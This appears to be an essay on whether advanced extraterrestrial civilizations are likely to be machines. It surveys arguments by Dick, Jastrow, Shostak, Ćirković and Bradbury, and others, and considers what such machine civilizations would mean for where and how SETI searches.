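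But even if civilizations typically have short lifetimes, some could be exceptions, and Dick's argument requires very few. If one civilization in a thousand survives and converts, machines still make up 99.9 percent of the total. Garrett's filter also has to destroy the machines, because an AI that kills its makers and carries on without them is a postbiological civilization.

A low survival rate is stronger evidence against the idea that such civilizations exist at all. If the galaxy produces one technological civilization every million years and one in a million survives, a long-lived one appears about once in a trillion years. Machines would then make up half of the total, but the total would almost always be zero.

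### Would they become machines?

The share of civilizations that become machines is harder to estimate because it depends on what other societies want. Dick admitted that social scientists have no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and that even a good theory might not predict our own future. In the abstract of *The Postbiological Universe*, Dick (2006) again called the outcome of cultural evolution unpredictable. The Intelligence Principle is therefore an assumption based on recent human history. Competition may explain why societies on Earth seek more intelligence, but a united civilization with no rivals within reach would have much less pressure to do so.

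A society could also decide to stay biological. In a passage Dick quotes, MacGowan and Ordway thought that a biological society could avoid domination by intelligent machines only by keeping them much less intelligent than itself and regularly destroying them or clearing their memories. Dick conceded that forecasters may underestimate moral objections to replacing a species, and he cited Francis Fukuyama's call to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. But he expected such objections to weaken over time.

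The passage of time supports Dick's argument if a ban can fail in any century and its failure is permanent. If the chance of failure were one in a million per century, about 10 percent of the societies with such a ban would give way over ten million years, and nearly all of them would over a billion. Restraint can therefore keep many civilizations biological for millions of years, but it has to be almost perfect to last for a billion. Older civilizations would then be less likely to still be biological, provided that biological societies survive long enough for their bans to fail.

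In *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, Vinn (2026) doubts that technology is the end point of intellect. He argues that humans built civilization to make up for their limits, using writing to extend memory, instruments to extend the senses and computers to extend thought. A mind without those limits would not need civilization or its tools. Successful civilizations might therefore create such minds and then abandon technology, or such minds might arise without technology by an unknown route.

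Vinn's unlimited mind is a thought experiment, and he describes no process that could directly produce one. Any real mind would presumably need energy and somewhere to store its memories. His more modest suggestion, that machine civilization could be a passing stage, is harder to dismiss, and Dick himself allowed that something might come after AI. A later stage would shorten the lifetime of machine civilizations and reduce their share, but it would not make the oldest minds biological again.

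### Why are we biological?

If Dick is right, a civilization picked at random has one chance in a million of being biological, yet ours is. This counts against him if we should expect to be typical observers. Zackrisson and colleagues apply the same expectation to galaxies. They estimate that about three-quarters of rocky planets are in galaxies that are mainly a rounded mass of stars, whereas ours is in a disk galaxy. They find a one-in-four chance of being in a disk galaxy unremarkable. But other research on supernovae would lower that chance to less than one in ten. They consider this a slight puzzle and suggest that some unknown factor may make disk galaxies better for life. By this standard, a one-in-a-million chance would be very strong evidence against Dick.

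The physicist Ken Olum made a similar argument about civilizations in *Conflict between Anthropic Reasoning and Observation* (2004). He reasoned that in an infinite universe, some civilizations have spread across their galaxies and have vastly more members than ours, so most observers should belong to one of them. Since we do not, he concluded that either our picture of the universe and its civilizations or the reasoning about typical observers is seriously flawed.

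The same argument works against Dick only if machine civilizations contain many minds. Rees suggested that an alien intelligence might be a single integrated mind. If every machine civilization were a single mind, a million of them would contain a million minds, while one biological civilization alongside them might contain eight billion. Most observers would then be biological even in Dick's universe.

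James Hartle and Mark Srednicki rejected the rule itself in *Are We Typical?* (2007). They imagined a theory that predicts far more intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere than humans on Earth. They argued that it would be absurd to reject this theory just because it makes humans unusual. We know we are human, and nobody selected us at random from all the intelligent beings in the solar system.

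The formula suggests another reply. For a given birth rate, Dick's universe contains exactly as many young biological civilizations as one in which every civilization dies after 1,000 years, plus the old machines. Civilizations like ours are therefore equally common in both, so being biological tells us nothing about whether the old machines exist. Philosophers get the same result from the self-indication assumption, which favors theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict. This exactly cancels the penalty a theory incurs for making us unusual. Nick Bostrom objected in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) that the assumption also requires us to be nearly certain, before anyone has looked, that the universe has a huge population.

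Bostrom preferred to reason as if we were a random sample from a "reference class" of observers, but he left open who belongs in it. If machine minds are not conscious, they may not count as observers, and then it is no surprise that we are biological. If they do count and are numerous, his rule gives a strong reason to think that very few civilizations survive to become machines.

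## What machine civilizations would mean for the search

Jastrow ended his 1978 essay in Time by predicting that a reply from our neighbors in space would arrive in another 15 or 20 years. He reasoned that they knew about us because television programs such as *I Love Lucy*, spreading at the speed of light, had already passed about 50 stars like the Sun. He told readers not to be surprised if the sender looked like Artoo Detoo, the robot in *Star Wars*.

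### The reply that did not come

*I Love Lucy* first aired in 1951, so its first episodes had traveled 27 light-years when Jastrow wrote. A reply arriving between 1993 and 1998, after a round trip of 42 to 47 years, would have come from 21 to 23.5 light-years away. If sunlike stars are spread evenly through space, about half to two-thirds of his 50 stars were close enough for a reply to arrive in time. No reply has come, although by now one could have arrived from 37 light-years away.

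This silence would be surprising only if civilizations were extremely common. The galaxy has roughly ten billion sunlike stars. If 10,000 of them have civilizations, the chance of finding one among any 50 of these stars is about 1 in 20,000. Jastrow could expect to find one among 50 only if the galaxy had about 200 million civilizations, and he gave no reason to think it did.

Neighbors with equipment like ours could probably not have picked up the programs anyway. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away the Square Kilometre Array, the best radio receiver of the near future, could detect Earth's signals after an hour of listening. The radar beams that astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids would be detectable at 12,000 light-years, and NASA's transmissions to its spacecraft at 65. Mobile phone signals would be detectable at only 4 light-years,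 just short of the nearest star. Signals from old television stations, which put much of their power into a narrow band, may have been detectable somewhat farther away.

In this calculation, the detection distance grows with the square root of the receiver's sensitivity, so a neighbor 22 light-years away would need a receiver about 30 times as sensitive to detect the leakage. That should be easy for a civilization a billion years ahead of us. If Jastrow was right about how advanced the neighbors are, either nobody lives around those few dozen stars or somebody does and didn't answer.

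### Shostak's short-lived target

Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, reached Jastrow's conclusion by starting from the invention of radio instead of the age of planets. Radio is what first makes a civilization detectable to SETI. Humans invented it around 1900 and the computer in 1945. In a talk reported in Wall's *Electronic E.T.*, Shostak said it doesn't matter whether thinking machines arrive in 2100 or 2250, because either way a society with radio builds its successors within a few centuries. Searches of planets with liquid water therefore "may be chasing a very short-lived prey," Shostak (2009) wrote in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*.

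Shostak then asked where machines would want to live. According to Space.com's *Looking for E.T.?*, he reasoned that they would need energy to run and matter to repair themselves, and both are plentiful near hot stars, black holes and neutron stars. *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (Edwards, 2010) adds the centers of galaxies for the same reason. Shostak also proposed Bok globules, small dense clouds of dust and gas at about 10 kelvin (−263 °C), because machines have to get rid of waste heat and can run more efficiently in cold surroundings. In the later talk he suggested looking along the line between two energy-rich places, in the hope of intercepting messages between them. He wanted to give these places only part of the search time and did not advise his colleagues to give up on Earth-like planets.

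Shostak's argument is about how long each kind of civilization exists, but a search depends on how long each kind is detectable. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, modeled a civilization whose technology grows exponentially at a rate α, while our instruments can recognize only technology between a lower level Kmin and an upper level Kmax. The civilization is then detectable for a time

τ = ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α

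If a civilization's technology doubles every five years, it is detectable for about 100 years. For a postbiological civilization with a growth rate α of at least 1 per year, the window is less than 20 years, so machines would be detectable for even less time than their makers. This assumes that growth continues at full speed throughout the window. A machine civilization that stopped growing while it was still detectable could remain detectable for a billion years.

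Shostak still expects machines. "My guess is that the aliens are going to be machines," he told Cosmic Log in *AI could make alien contact easier for 'Project Hail Mary'* (2026). He also admitted that he might have to pay up on a bet he made more than 20 years ago, when he wagered a cup of coffee that astronomers would find evidence of aliens by about 2025. He said he had based the date on how fast search equipment was improving. But better equipment brings a discovery closer only if there is something to discover, and the rate of improvement doesn't show whether there is.

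### Machines that listen

Dick agreed that machines would not need planets and would probably prefer not to be tied to them, but he expected less than Shostak did from a search for their signals. He thought machines might well use radio among themselves, and he quoted Shklovskii and Sagan's observation that very long-lived beings would not mind waiting for an answer from another star. But the machines would have little reason to address beings as primitive as us, so astronomers would have to eavesdrop, which is harder than receiving a signal aimed at Earth.

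Under Dick's Intelligence Principle, machines would always want to learn more, so he expected them to be more interested in receiving signals than in sending them. He thought they might even be studying us from nearby. He therefore wanted researchers to work harder on composing messages that a machine could understand. The philosopher Susan Schneider, writing in Nautilus, thought it reckless to send any. She argued that an alien AI's goals might conflict with those of living things, and that we should not call attention to ourselves until we are confident that superintelligent AI poses no threat to us.

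In his Nautilus essay, Martin Rees thought a detected signal was less likely to be a message than a by-product, or even a malfunction, of some machine beyond our understanding. A message might also be hard to recognize, because good compression removes a signal's regular patterns and makes it look like noise.

### The cold outer galaxy

The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed a different place to look. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assumed that advanced civilizations want to process as much information as they can. Physics limits how much they can process with a given amount of energy E:

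maximum number of bits = E / (k T ln 2)

Here T is the temperature of the computer in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The limit exists because a computer that erases a bit must release a minimum amount of heat proportional to its temperature. The same energy can therefore process 30 times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

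Starlight warms objects in space, and it is weaker farther from the center of the galaxy. In the outermost regions, temperature falls with the square root of the distance, so a machine that moves four times as far out would have half the absolute temperature and could do twice as much computing with the same energy. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are also rarer there. The outer galaxy has fewer heavy elements, but Ćirković and Bradbury did not see this as a drawback. Stars make heavy elements by burning hydrogen, which wastes most of the energy, whereas machines could fuse the hydrogen themselves. The growing scarcity of all matter limits the migration.

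They also considered cold clouds, but doubted that these would last long enough for a long-lived civilization. Giant molecular clouds are as cold as Shostak's globules, but they form massive stars and break up within about a million years. Bok globules are smaller but also form stars, so they may be no better as a permanent home.

The case for the rim is weaker than it looks, however, because machines could get most of the benefit of cold from nearby dark space. By the paper's figures for starlight and background radiation near the Sun, a black object far from any star in our part of the galaxy would cool to about 3.5 kelvin. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps everything above about 2.7 kelvin, even at the rim. A machine that left a warm planet for the dark space nearby could therefore process about 86 times as many bits with the same energy, but going on to the rim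 would add only about a quarter more.

Shostak would look for machines near galactic centers, while Ćirković and Bradbury would look at the rim. Both proposals start from what a computer needs, but Shostak's puts energy first and theirs puts efficiency first. A hot star can give off 10,000 times as much power as the Sun. A room-temperature machine that used all of it would need 86 times as much energy per bit as a machine at 3.5 kelvin, but it would still compute over a hundred times faster than a cold machine with the whole output of a sunlike star. The hot star would burn out within tens of millions of years. A civilization in a hurry would therefore do better at the hot star, though it would get more computation from its fuel in the cold. The Intelligence Principle doesn't settle which a machine would prefer. Rees, who also expected machines, still thought it sensible to search Earth-like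 planets around long-lived stars first.

### How to recognize a machine civilization

In *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, Tolley (2020) points out that SETI's methods cannot show whether living beings or machines produced a technosignature, meaning any observable sign of technology. The best evidence for machines would be a technosignature from a planetary system with no sign of life. Even that would be ambiguous, because living beings elsewhere could be running the machines, as we run rovers on apparently lifeless Mars, or the builders could have died out and left a beacon behind.

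A signal from one of Shostak's targets would pose the same difficulty. Life could hardly have evolved beside a short-lived hot star, so the signal would have to come from travelers or their equipment. This would make machines more likely, but the source could still be an outpost of a biological civilization. Astronomers would probably have to decode a message or send a probe to find out.

Ćirković, in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, wanted SETI to look mainly for large engineering works instead of messages. The standard example is a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds a star, captures its light and re-emits the energy as infrared heat. Astronomers could search for this heat even if no one were sending us signals. With Bradbury, he also proposed looking for engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, which would test the idea of migration to the rim. But they expected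 migrating civilizations to be compact and efficient, and admitted these traits would make the civilizations hard to detect. The closer a computer's temperature is to that of the background radiation, the less its heat stands out. Finding nothing at the edges of other galaxies would therefore not rule out migration, because the migrants could be too cold to see.

### What silence shows

Astronomers have found no sign of life beyond Earth, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I'm very optimistic there's life out there* (2026). Searches continue, including COSMIC at the Very Large Array, a radio observatory in New Mexico. KAZU's *Calling All Aliens* (2026) describes COSMIC as the most ambitious yet. Modern receivers can monitor millions of radio channels at once, but Sheikh and colleagues note that many searches could detect only transmitters far more powerful than any on Earth. They also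 report that a leading radio program typically observes each target for three five-minute periods, so it could easily miss an occasional signal. Most targeted searches have concentrated on stars that might have habitable planets, a focus Shostak criticized.

Ćirković and Bradbury predicted that conventional radio searches of nearby stars would find nothing. These searches have found nothing in the twenty years since, but this is poor evidence for machines at the galaxy's rim, because an empty galaxy would produce the same result. Jastrow's conclusion is similarly hard to test. He claimed that if intelligent life is common, most of it has moved beyond our stage. Failed searches can make it less likely that intelligent life is common, but we can't tell from them what share of existing civilizations are machines.

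The fact that we have detected no other civilizations is some evidence against very long lifetimes. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) estimates that, on optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, about one civilization would exist at a time if each lasted 5,000 years. Civilizations that last between 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap without ever detecting one another. This would not explain the lack of detections if machine civilizations last a billion years, because on the same assumptions about 200,000 of them would exist now. Either civilizations arise much less often than those assumptions imply, or the machines produce very little that we can detect.

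### Why the machines are not here

The Fermi paradox is a more serious objection than radio silence. A biological species might stay at home because the journey to another star takes longer than a lifetime. Machines could switch themselves off on the way, repair themselves on arrival, build copies from local materials and do without a habitable planet. This makes their absence harder to explain, especially given the long head start that Jastrow's argument allows them. In *Looking for E.T.?*, Shostak suggested that the first machines might come to dominate the intelligence of the whole galaxy, which would make the problem worse.

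Dick answered that the psychology of machines may be very different from ours. Expansion may be a habit of animals that compete for territory, and machines might not share it. This is possible, but it fits badly with his argument that civilizations become machines, which assumes we know one of their motives, a universal drive for more intelligence. More matter and energy would allow more computing, so that drive seems to favor expansion.

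Ćirković and Bradbury have a better reply, because they argue that a civilization that wants to compute well has a reason to stay together. Signals take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so a mind spread across it would think extremely slowly. They compared advanced civilizations to city-states instead of empires, and suggested that they might leave younger civilizations alone so that each could develop its own ideas. But a civilization could send out independent copies that never needed to think together. Any explanation based on motives has to apply to nearly every civilization for billions of years, because a single one that kept copying itself could fill the galaxy. Such an explanation becomes harder to believe the more machine civilizations Jastrow's argument predicts.

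*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes a compromise in which rational machines expand quietly, leaving only faint technosignatures. This proposal doesn't require every machine to stay at home, and it is hard to rule out because astronomers have searched little of even our own solar system for small artificial objects. Sheikh and colleagues calculated that the former Arecibo telescope, with the most powerful radar ever built, could have detected a reflective balloon 41 meters across from about 22 million kilometers away, less than half the distance to Mars at its closest. Machines have plainly not dismantled the planets for raw material, but a silent probe of that size could be orbiting beyond Mars unnoticed.
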